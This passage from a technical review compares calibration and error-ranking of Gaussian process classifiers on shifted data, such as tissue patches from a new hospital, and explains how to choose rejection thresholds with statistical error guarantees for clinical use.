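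On the new hospital's patches, the variational classifier's calibration error was about eight times that of the sampled classifier. The variational classifier's error rose from 0.087 on PCam to 0.173 at the new hospital, but Zheng and colleagues warn that PCam and CAMELYON17-WILDS are different data sets, so the rise does not measure how much changing hospitals worsened calibration. The sampled classifier's calibration error was lower at the new hospital than on PCam.

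The class AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates tumour from healthy tissue, is almost the same for both classifiers. It does not measure how well a classifier separates its errors from its correct predictions. A high class AUROC with low accuracy means the cutoff of 0.5 is in the wrong place. If the classifier's scores follow normal distributions with equal variance in the two classes, an AUROC of 0.994 allows an accuracy of about 96% at the best cutoff.

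Two imaginary classifiers show how little the class AUROC reveals about rejection. Each labels ten patches with tumour and ten without, and gives them these tumour probabilities:

| Patches | Classifier E | Classifier F |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with tumour, labelled correctly | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 with tumour, missed | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 10 without tumour | 0.10 | 0.05 |

E and F both have a class AUROC of 1, an accuracy of 85% and a miss rate of 30%, close to the variational classifier's results at the new hospital. If a hospital rejects each one's three least confident predictions, E's three errors are removed and its accuracy rises to 100%. The same step removes three correct tumour labels from F, and its accuracy falls to 82%.

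Zheng and colleagues suggest that the variational fit was overconfident because it understates the posterior variance. Understated variance can't explain the 12.5-point gap in accuracy, because the latent variance never changes a two-class label. The gap must come from the latent means. If half the new hospital's patches show tumour, the missed tumours make up 15.2% of all patches, equal to the classifier's total error rate. The variational classifier therefore seems to have given tumour probabilities that were too low there, and almost never to have called healthy tissue a tumour.

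Overconfidence alone can't explain the calibration error either. A classifier that is 84.8% accurate and overconfident everywhere can have a calibration error of at most 0.152, because confidence can't exceed 1. The reported error is 0.173, so some predictions were probably underconfident. Tumour probabilities that were consistently too low would produce both faults, because the classifier would miss some tumours and detect others with too little confidence.

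Judging by the table, rejection might remove a smaller share of the sampled classifier's errors than of the variational classifier's. The sampled classifier is better calibrated and makes far fewer errors, but it makes them with more confidence. Even if the variational classifier's errors accounted for its entire negative log-likelihood of 0.323, each would contribute 2.1 on average, which corresponds to a probability of 12% for the true label. The sampled classifier is wrong on only 2.7% of patches, and its calibration error of 0.021 implies an average confidence of at least 95%. Its correct predictions can therefore contribute at most about 0.07 of its negative log-likelihood of 0.183. Its errors must contribute at least 4.3 each on average, which corresponds to a probability of at most about 1.4% for the true label. Zheng and colleagues reported no failure AUROC or accuracy-rejection curve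 that would settle whether rejection removes a smaller share of these errors.

They also point out that the comparison does not isolate the effect of variational inference, because the two classifiers differ in their inducing points and in how their kernel parameters were set. The variational classifier's lengthscale started at 64, and the optimiser could change it. For the sampled classifier, they fixed the amplitude at 1 and set the lengthscale to the typical distance between training patches, about 49 on PCam and 54 on the other data set.

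In a test on 50,000 PCam patches, raising the sampled classifier's lengthscale from 49 to 200 increased its calibration error from 0.050 to 0.072. This increase is more than half the gap in calibration error between the two classifiers on PCam.

In another test, they varied the number of patches used in the kernel approximation. With 100 patches, the approximation missed 14.2% of the prior variance and the calibration error was 0.045. With 500 patches, the figures were 6.7% and 0.053. Calibration got slightly worse as the approximation came closer to the full model, which can happen when the model itself is wrong. The rise is small, about twice the standard deviation between seeds in the main PCam experiment, and the test gives no evidence about the variational classifier.

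A plain neural network trained on the same 512 features did even worse at the new hospital. In a single run, it was 81.1% accurate, missed 37.7% of the tumours and had a calibration error of 0.189. Again, missed tumours would account for nearly all the errors. So a classifier without a variational posterior can have the same fault, although the sampled classifier's results show that the features don't make it inevitable.

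### Variational classifiers against exact ones

The variational approximation can also be tested against a model that needs none. Williams, Tetali and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification*, turn classification into regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. They first soften each label into probabilities. With two classes and a smoothing setting of 0.99, the observed class gets 0.995 and the other 0.005. They then convert these probabilities into log-ratios, which gives a target of about 3.7 for one class and −3.7 for the other. A Gaussian process fits these targets with a fixed noise variance, and a softmax function converts its predictions back into probabilities.

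They compared this method with a standard variational classifier on seven public data sets from the UCI repository, each with 15,000 to 130,000 examples. Both methods used 200 to 500 inducing points. Each cell below gives the variational result and then the regression result, averaged over five random splits.

| Data set | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
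| EEG | 81%, 89% | 0.40, 0.26 | 0.04, 0.03 |
| HTRU2 | 98%, 98% | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| MAGIC | 86%, 87% | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| MiniBoo | 90%, 91% | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.03, 0.03 |
| Drive | 99%, 99% | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Letter | 96%, 95% | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| MoCap | 97%, 99% | 0.11, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.05 |

Williams and colleagues conclude that there is a clear gap between the regression-type methods and the rest, including variational classifiers. Their table supports this for accuracy on EEG and MoCap, but not for calibration, where the regression-type and variational classifiers never differ by more than 0.01. The large calibration gaps come from two other methods, which add auxiliary variables to make sampling easier and had calibration errors of 0.48 and 0.28 on Letter.

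The calibration errors reported on the easiest data sets are doubtful. On Drive, the variational classifier's negative log-likelihood of 0.03 means it gives the true class an average probability of at least 97%. The calibration error then can't be above about 0.03, yet the reported value is 0.05. The code may have compared each bin's accuracy with the middle of the bin instead of the average confidence in it. With ten bins, the top one runs from 0.9 to 1, so a classifier that was always right and certain would get an error of 0.05. The negative log-likelihoods don't have this problem. They are nearly equal except on EEG and MoCap, where the variational classifier is less accurate.

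An exact posterior did not guarantee calibration. On artificial data with three overlapping classes, Williams and colleagues found that their method became overconfident when the smoothing setting was close to 1, and that 0.9 gave the most stable results. The variational classifiers were the most accurate methods on artificial data with more than 64 classes.

Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018) introduced an earlier regression method, the Dirichlet-based classifier, in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities, and its parameters act like counts of each class. The method treats a label as one count for the observed class plus a small constant for every class. With a constant of 0.01, the observed class gets a regression target of −0.33 with a noise variance of 0.69. Every other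 class gets a target of −6.9 with a noise variance of 4.6, because one label is weak evidence about the other classes.

They tested this method against variational classification on nine data sets, the largest with 4 million training examples. Both methods stayed close to the diagonal in the reliability diagrams. Ordinary regression on the raw labels strayed from it because its probabilities were too cautious, but a correction fitted on held-out labels fixed this.

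Milios and colleagues also plotted the spread of class probabilities under each posterior. The Dirichlet-based method had a narrower spread than the variational classifier, although both were well calibrated on average. Because each input has only one label, the diagrams can't show which spread is right.

The two studies disagree about speed. Milios and colleagues found their Dirichlet-based method far faster than variational classification, but when Williams and colleagues tested both on MiniBoo, the variational classifier took 46 seconds and the Dirichlet-based method took 5,587. In the later study, the variational classifier learned from small batches while the regression methods used the whole training set at every step, which probably explains much of the difference.

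### Neural networks in front of the Gaussian process

The results are worse when a neural network learns its features together with the Gaussian process. *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (Tran, Bonilla and colleagues, 2018) tested three published ways to combine Gaussian processes with convolutional image models. On CIFAR-100, one hybrid, GPDNN, was underconfident, and the other two were overconfident. One of these was stochastic variational deep kernel learning, which trains a network and a variational Gaussian process together. Tran and colleagues use each bin's midpoint as its confidence, the practice that would explain the odd result on Drive, but that alone can't produce errors in opposite directions.

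Their own method replaces the Gaussian process with an approximation built from random features, and uses Monte Carlo dropout for both this layer and the network. On CIFAR-100, it had an error rate of 35% and a calibration error of 0.050. When they applied dropout to the network inside GPDNN, that hybrid misclassified 82% of the test images and had a calibration error of 0.527. Because it was right only 18% of the time, a calibration error that large means it was extremely overconfident. The change in how they trained the network turned an underconfident hybrid into an overconfident one.

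Tran and colleagues found that an ordinary network with dropout did about as well as their new method. They concluded that most of the performance comes from the convolutional layers, and that adding a Gaussian process doesn't fix a network's poor calibration. Their test images came from the same collection as the training images, so poor calibration can occur without a shift in the data.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested classifiers on data that differed from their training data. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. One classifier had a variational Gaussian process as its last layer, with 100 inducing points for each of the ten classes.

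The Gaussian process did not outperform two simpler methods that also put uncertainty only in the last layer. Those two did slightly worse than a plain network, with a median calibration error of about 0.135 over the distorted test sets, compared with 0.127. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks did better, with an error of 0.037. On this evidence, a variational last layer brought no advantage under distribution shift.

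Two details may have put the Gaussian process at a disadvantage. Ovadia and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy on validation data, but tuned the other methods by log-likelihood, which rewards good probabilities. They also added a linear term to the kernel. With such a term, the latent mean can keep growing far from the training data instead of returning to zero, so the classifier can make confident predictions there. They had trouble training Gaussian processes on their larger tasks, including one with 37 million examples and another with 1,000 classes, so the result comes from small images.

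### Experiments that rejected predictions

Filippone and Girolami measured how accuracy changes as Gaussian process classifiers reject more cases, but their classifiers used expectation propagation or sampling instead of a variational fit. Each classifier rejected cases whose class probability fell in a band around 0.5, which they widened in steps of 0.01. They then computed the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases rejected, and divided it by the largest share the classifier rejected.

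One study compared a support vector machine, with probabilities fitted to its scores, against three Gaussian process classifiers. The first Gaussian process used the single best kernel parameters, the second sampled the kernel parameters, and the third sampled both the kernel parameters and the latent function. The support vector machine generally had the smallest area under the accuracy-rejection curve and was more often confident when wrong. The Gaussian process with fixed kernel parameters had the second smallest area, and the one that sampled both generally had the largest.

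Filippone and Girolami interpret a larger area as a sign of more reliable uncertainty estimates. But the classifiers make different errors, so better ranking may explain only part of the gain. Some training sets also had only 20 or 50 examples, which favours averaging over the kernel parameters. Averaging would probably help variational classifiers, which usually fix the kernel parameters too, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

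Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures*, come closest to directly testing the latent variance. They built detectors that label pictures as natural or AI-generated. One part of the system feeds a neural network's output into a variational Gaussian process with 1,000 inducing points and uses the latent variance as an uncertainty score. They trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion and tested on pictures from five other generators, including one that makes only faces.

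The researchers combined the latent variance with five other scores. Three came from Fisher information, which measures how strongly an input would change the network's parameters, and two came from Monte Carlo dropout. A search algorithm chose the weights and a rejection threshold to maximise the share of correct predictions kept plus the share of errors rejected. For their main network, the latent variance and the total Fisher information had the highest weights.

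On images from unseen generators, the combined score rejected about 70% of the detector's errors. The prediction probability was a good rejection score for familiar pictures but a worse one for the new pictures. This fits the view that the latent variance is most useful for detecting inputs that differ from the training data. It also suggests that a network in front of the kernel need not make every unfamiliar picture indistinguishable from familiar ones.

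Yumlembam and colleagues also made small changes to pictures to make the detector mislabel them. The combined score rejected about 61% of the successful attacks, and the latent variance alone rejected up to 80%. The higher figure doesn't prove that the variance ranks errors better, since a score that rejected every picture would reach 100%. They report that the combined score rarely rejected correct predictions under attack but sometimes rejected correct predictions about pictures from newer generators.

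These results cover only one threshold, not a whole accuracy-rejection curve, and they are not evidence of calibration. The combined score, which Yumlembam and colleagues call well calibrated, is a weighted sum of standardised numbers rather than a probability, so there is no observed frequency for it to match.

### What the results support, and what is missing

| Study | Gaussian process classifier | Shifted test data | Calibration | Ranking of errors |
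|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | variational and sampled | yes, a new hospital | yes | no |
| Williams and colleagues | variational and exact regression | no | yes | no |
| Milios and colleagues | variational and Dirichlet-based | no | yes | no |
| Tran and colleagues | hybrids with convolutional models | no | yes | no |
| Ovadia and colleagues | variational last layer | yes, distorted photographs | yes | no |
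| Filippone and Girolami | expectation propagation and sampled | no | no | yes, mixed with accuracy |
| Yumlembam and colleagues | variational with a deep kernel | yes, new image generators | no | yes, at one threshold |

Users can reasonably expect calibration errors of a few percentage points when they apply a variational classifier to fixed features and familiar data, although the error on PCam was 0.087. If a network learns the features at the same time, they should expect no better calibration than from the network alone unless a reliability diagram shows otherwise.

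These experiments give no reason to trust the variational classifier's stated probabilities on shifted data. The classifier failed at the new hospital, and on distorted photographs it did no better than other methods that also failed. The results with unseen image generators give some support for rejecting predictions by latent variance when the inputs have changed, but they come from one research group and one kind of task.

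The most obvious missing experiment would compare latent variance with class probability as rejection scores for one variational classifier, on both familiar and shifted data. It needs only the latent mean, latent variance and true label for each test patch, so anyone who has trained such a classifier could run it without further training.

Nobody seems to have compared variational and sampled classifiers at a new hospital using the same kernel parameters and inducing points. Zheng and colleagues could do this by passing the variational classifier's final settings to a sampler. If the sampled classifier missed as many tumours as the variational one, the misses would be due to the settings rather than the variational posterior.

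A third experiment would use a few hundred labels from the new hospital to correct the variational classifier's probabilities. The classifier's class AUROC of 0.994 suggests that moving the cutoff would recover most of the lost accuracy. The correction would need to shift the probabilities as well as scale them, because temperature scaling alone moves them towards or away from 0.5 but never across it.

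## Setting a rejection threshold and checking that it holds

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how every possible threshold would have performed on one test set. A deployed classifier needs a single threshold, fixed before new cases arrive, and some assurance about the error rate it will give. That assurance has to come from labelled data not used in training, and it holds only while new cases resemble those data.

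### Choosing the threshold on separate data

Setting a threshold to meet a workload target doesn't require labels. If pathologists can read 10% of patches, the hospital can compute uncertainty scores for a batch of recent patches and set the threshold at the 90th percentile.

Setting a threshold to meet an error target requires labelled patches, but reading the threshold off the test curve tends to underestimate its error rate, because this favours thresholds whose test patches happened to contain few errors. Suppose a hospital wants at most 2% errors among the patches it keeps, and picks the lowest rejection rate at which the curve shows 2%. A threshold that keeps 200 test patches and has a true error rate of 3% will, by chance, show 4 errors or fewer on 28% of test sets. If the hospital tried ten such thresholds, each on its own patches, at least one would appear to meet the target 96%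 of the time. Thresholds on one curve share most of their patches, so the real figure is lower than 96%, but it is above 28%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, chose thresholds for image classifiers on one half of a set of labelled photographs and checked them on the other half. On CIFAR-100, the strictest threshold kept about 1,000 images in each half. Its error rate on those images was 1.2% in the half used to choose it and 1.9% in the other. On ImageNet, with about 25,000 images in each half, the two rates never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

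So the hospital should choose the threshold on a validation set and use the test set only to check it. The choice of threshold then no longer biases the test error rate downward, but if the validation error rate exactly equals the target, the true rate is still above the target about half the time. To be reasonably sure of meeting the target, the hospital needs a threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the error rate is no higher than the target.

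### An upper bound for one threshold

Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold in advance and tries it on fresh labelled patches. The classifier keeps 200 of them and gets 4 wrong, an observed error rate of 2%. The 95% upper bound is the Clopper-Pearson limit introduced earlier, the true error rate b at which 4 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. For k errors among n kept cases, it solves

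Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. For 4 errors in 200, b is about 4.5%. A hospital with a 5% target can use this threshold, and one with a 4% target cannot, although the observed rate is only half of 4%.

The same equation gives the smallest useful validation set. With no errors, the hospital needs 59 kept cases to certify a 5% error rate at 95% confidence, and 299 to certify 1%. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) gives 22 error-free cases for a 10% error rate at 90% confidence, and its method makes no predictions for any group of cases that has fewer.

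### Selection with guaranteed risk

The bound above holds for one threshold fixed in advance. A user who tries several and keeps the best has several chances to be fooled, so each bound has to be stricter. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, makes this correction while searching for the threshold that keeps the most cases. With 1,000 labelled patches, a 5% target and 95% confidence, it works like this:

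1. Sort the patches by the classifier's confidence.
2. Use the confidence of the middle patch as a trial threshold, which keeps about 500.
3. Count the errors among the kept patches and compute the upper bound, but with 0.05 replaced by 0.05/10 = 0.005.
4. If the bound is below 5%, move the threshold halfway towards keeping everything. Otherwise move it halfway towards keeping nothing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until ten thresholds have had their turn, then return the last one with its bound.

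Narrowing 1,000 positions down to one takes ten halvings (log₂(1,000), rounded up). Each of the ten bounds fails with probability at most 0.5%, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%.

The last threshold tried may have a bound slightly above the target, so the user should check the bound before using that threshold. The errors found so far also determine which threshold comes next, whereas the proof treats each threshold as fixed. The correction is still enough if the true error rate only rises as the user keeps more cases, because a search that wrongly turns down a safe threshold then tries only safer ones. It may not be enough if the rate dips along the way.

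A stricter alternative is to write down a list of K thresholds before looking at any errors and divide 0.05 by K. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does this, and returns no threshold if none passes. Another is to choose the threshold on one half of the validation data and test it once on the other half, which needs no correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a study of software that checks mathematical answers, offers both options. The table compares what each would say about an observed error rate of 2%:

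| Procedure | Kept cases | Errors | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed in advance | 200 | 4 | 4.5% |
| Ten thresholds tried | 200 | 4 | 6.2% |
| A list of 100 thresholds | 200 | 4 | 7.6% |
| Chosen on one half, tested on the other | 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| One threshold, Hoeffding's inequality | 200 | 4 | 10.7% |

If the hospital with a 5% target tried ten thresholds before choosing one, it can no longer use that threshold. It could if it had kept 400 patches with 8 errors, because the bound, corrected for the ten tries, would then be about 4.6%. Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the looser limit mentioned earlier on the noise in the curve, is a poor choice here when errors are rare.

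Each option evaluated on the same labels counts as a separate test. A hospital that tries ten thresholds on the latent variance and ten on the class probability has run twenty tests. Gogulapati therefore corrects for every combination of score, threshold and validation set size. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds, so it claims no guarantee and uses held-out data to show how the rule behaves.

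In Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests, the error rate on fresh images stayed below the bound in all 38 reported combinations of network, data set and target error rate. For example, a network with a 6.5% error rate on CIFAR-10 could keep 79% of fresh images with a guaranteed error rate below 1%, at 99.9% confidence. Its actual error rate on the images it kept was 0.92%.

### What the guarantee covers

The promise applies to the average error rate among kept cases, over many cases drawn from the same population as the validation set. It does not apply to an individual patch, and the error rate in a given week can be higher. It also covers only the classifier that the hospital validated. If the hospital retrains a Gaussian process and the optimiser finds a different amplitude, a cut-off of 0.5 on the latent variance no longer has the same meaning, so the hospital has to validate again.

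*When should we trust the annotation?* shows that a guarantee's usefulness depends on what counts as a correct answer. The study applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to its molecule-identification software, which ranks up to 256 candidates for each mass spectrum. The researchers set the threshold on half of the test spectra and checked it on the other half, at 99.9% confidence. When an answer counted as correct if the true molecule was among the top 20 candidates, the software could keep up to 87% of spectra with a guaranteed error rate below 50%. When the top candidate had to be right, it could keep only a small share, because that candidate was wrong for about 87% of spectra.

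Without any rejection, the top 20 missed the true molecule for about 52% of spectra. Rejecting 13% of them, which leaves 87% coverage, lowered this error rate by only a few points. The error rate on the second half stayed below every target. But the binomial bound assumes that errors are independent, and the 17,556 test spectra come from only 2,998 molecules. If spectra of one molecule fall in both halves, the check on the second half can't detect a failure of that assumption. Tissue patches from one slide have the same problem, so a hospital should put all patches from a slide in either the validation set or the test set.

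### When the data change

None of these bounds covers data from a different source. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, 2026) tested what happens to a frozen threshold. They trained groups of five neural networks on 5,000 ultrasound images to tell malignant thyroid nodules from benign ones. Their uncertainty score was the mutual information, which here measures how much the five networks disagree.

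Their rule sends an image to a radiologist if the disagreement is above a cut-off. Otherwise the system recommends a biopsy when the probability of malignancy is high, suggests none when it is low, and sends everything in between to the radiologist. They chose the cut-offs on 400 images that they had used for nothing else, aiming for 80% of images to pass the disagreement check and for 95% of biopsy recommendations and 98% of "no biopsy" suggestions to be correct. They then applied the rule unchanged to 614 images from another data set.

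| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Images showing a malignant nodule | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were right | 95.1% | 62.4% |
| Errors among the images kept | 4.7% | 36.6% |

The workload doubled and the error rate rose almost eightfold. The networks mislabelled about 33% of the new images when they labelled every one, so at this setting the images that the rule kept were no more likely to be labelled correctly than the rest. A stricter cut-off, meant to let half the images through, let through only 20.5%. After the probability step, the system kept 100 images and mislabelled 22 of them.

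The share of biopsy recommendations that were correct fell partly because fewer of the nodules were malignant. On the original data, the system recommended a biopsy for 79.8% of malignant nodules and about 10% of benign ones. With the same two rates and 38.4% malignant nodules, about 83% of the recommendations would be correct. On the new data, the system recommended a biopsy for 58% of malignant nodules and 22% of benign ones. The remaining drop, from 83% to 62%, must come from the images and how the researchers cropped them.

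The cut-offs were unstable even within the original data. Sadib and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on five splits, and the probability below which the system suggested no biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38. Few of the 400 validation images had a low probability of malignancy, so this cut-off depended on a handful of cases. The share of images sent to a radiologist ranged from 23% to 39%.

A cut-off on the latent variance of a Gaussian process can fail in the same way. A new stain can raise the variances, so that the hospital rejects more patches and its workload grows. If feature collapse hides the new stain, the hospital rejects as many patches as before but may keep more errors. A steady rejection rate therefore does not prove that the error rate is steady. A variational classifier that misses 30% of tumours at a new hospital, like the one in the earlier tissue experiment, could do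 so without any change in workload.

A hospital can restore its planned workload at a new site by recomputing the percentile on unlabelled patches, but it can't restore the error rate that way. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that unlabelled inputs can reveal a shift in the features, but that without assumptions about the kind of shift, only labelled cases from the new site can certify a threshold for each class.

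Labelling also has to continue after the system goes into use. Pathologists label the rejected patches as part of their work, but the error rate concerns the kept patches, which nobody checks. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes drawing a random sample of cases from each time window, labelling them, and computing an upper bound on the share of all cases that are both kept and wrong. The bound stays valid however often the user looks at it, and dividing it by the share of cases kept gives a bound on the error rate. If the classifier keeps 80% of patches and at most 4% of all patches are kept and wrong, the error rate among the kept ones is at most 5%.

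### When one class is rare

A threshold can meet its error target and still fail on the cases that matter most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patches show tumour and a perfectly calibrated classifier sorts the patches into three groups:

| Group | Patches | Probability of tumour | Tumours | Label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1% | 9 | no tumour | 9 |
| B | 60 | 20% | 12 | no tumour | 12 |
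| C | 40 | 72.5% | 29 | tumour | 11 |

Without rejection, accuracy is 96.8% and the classifier finds 29 of the 50 tumours. If the hospital rejects the least certain 10% of patches, which are groups B and C, accuracy on the rest rises to 99%. But the classifier labels every remaining patch "no tumour", so it misses all 9 tumours among them.

This result could be good or bad, depending on what happens to the rejected patches. If a pathologist reads them and makes no mistakes, the hospital finds 41 tumours instead of 29, and rejection has helped. If the rejected patches wait for weeks, or if someone quotes the 99% as evidence that the classifier can recognise tumours, rejection has done harm. The accuracy figure is the same in each case. Sadib and colleagues instead report what happened to the malignant nodules. In the original data, the system recommended a biopsy for 79.8%, sent 19.8% to a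 radiologist and suggested no biopsy for 0.4%.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, tested this on a related method that gives each chemical compound a set of possible labels and abstains when the set contains both labels. A single threshold, chosen so that the set would include the true label 90% of the time, met that target on average. For the rarer class, however, the set included the true label only 64.8% of the time when that class made up 23% of compounds, 38.9% at 16%, and 4.2% at 8%. Separate thresholds raised all three figures to about 90% or above.

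Separate thresholds led to more abstention. In the data set with the rarest class, the average prediction set grew from 0.99 to 1.75 labels out of a possible 2, so the method abstained on most compounds. Separate thresholds also need enough cases of each kind. The classifier in the tumour example labels only 40 patches "tumour", and even if all 40 were right, that would be too few to certify a 5% error rate.

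Another remedy is an uncertainty score that focuses on the dangerous class. *Not Just How Much, But Where* explains why the plain variance of the class probability works poorly for this. If a class has an average probability of μ, its variance can't exceed μ(1 − μ). At an average probability of 0.06, the variance is therefore at most about 0.056, however much the posterior samples disagree. The paper divides each class's variance by twice its average probability, which largely removes this limit.

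Its main test used 39,970 photographs of retinas, sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of which need treatment. After rejecting 20% of the patients by the new score, the network labelled 30.2% of the remaining serious cases as safe. The figure was 33.9% with mutual information, 40.9% with the plain variance of the serious classes and 43.9% with the highest class probability.

The class probability did worst here because it estimates the chance of any error, and the test counted only missed serious cases. Chow's rule addresses this by rejecting on expected loss, which, for a patient whom the network labels safe, is proportional to the stated probability of a serious grade. The ten scores compared did not include this one, so the experiment doesn't show that a variance score is necessary. The ranking of the scores also changed when the researchers used Monte Carlo dropout instead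 of variational inference. Whichever score is best, a miss rate of 30% among the kept patients is too high for use.

Rejection can also benefit some groups of people more than others. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) compares rejection by uncertainty alone with a method that also rejects predictions likely to be unfair. Uncertainty alone gave slightly better overall performance, particularly in predicting income. The other method made error rates more equal across groups and missed a smaller share of positives among women and Black people.

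### Pooling results from several folds

Pooling the test predictions from several folds into one curve can distort it even if every classifier ranks its own predictions perfectly. Suppose two classifiers make five test predictions each, and each is wrong only on its least confident one. The first classifier's confidences are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and the second's are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60. Each classifier's own curve reaches 100% accuracy after one rejection in five. Rejecting the same fraction of the pooled predictions removes two from the second classifier and leaves the first classifier's error at 0.95, so accuracy is 87.5%. The pooled curve doesn't reach 100% until six of the ten predictions are rejected.

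In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, pooling raised the AURC of the better single network from a fold average of 0.0045 to 0.0072, while that of the two averaged networks fell slightly, from 0.0022 to 0.0020. The single network's AURC was therefore about twice that of the averaged networks before pooling and 3.6 times after.

Sadib and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing each score with its percentile rank within its own fold before pooling. With mutual information as the score, the pooled AURC was 0.04499, almost identical to the fold average of 0.04503. Percentile ranks are the right choice if the user will set a new threshold after every retraining. If a hospital plans to keep its old threshold when it retrains, the curve from raw pooled scores is closer to the performance it will get.

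### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge whether a classifier can safely reject its uncertain predictions:

- The uncertainty score, including the software function that computed it, because "predictive variance" can mean three different numbers.
- The accuracy with nothing rejected.
- The accuracy-rejection curve on data that played no part in choosing the threshold, with bootstrap bands, and with a note on whether the folds were pooled.
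- The error rate at two or three coverages that the user might adopt, each with the number of cases kept and an upper bound.
- A reliability diagram of the class probabilities.
- Results for each class, giving the share of cases that the classifier keeps and labels correctly, keeps and gets wrong, and rejects.
- The rejection rate and error rate of the same frozen threshold on data from another source, such as a hospital that supplied no training data.
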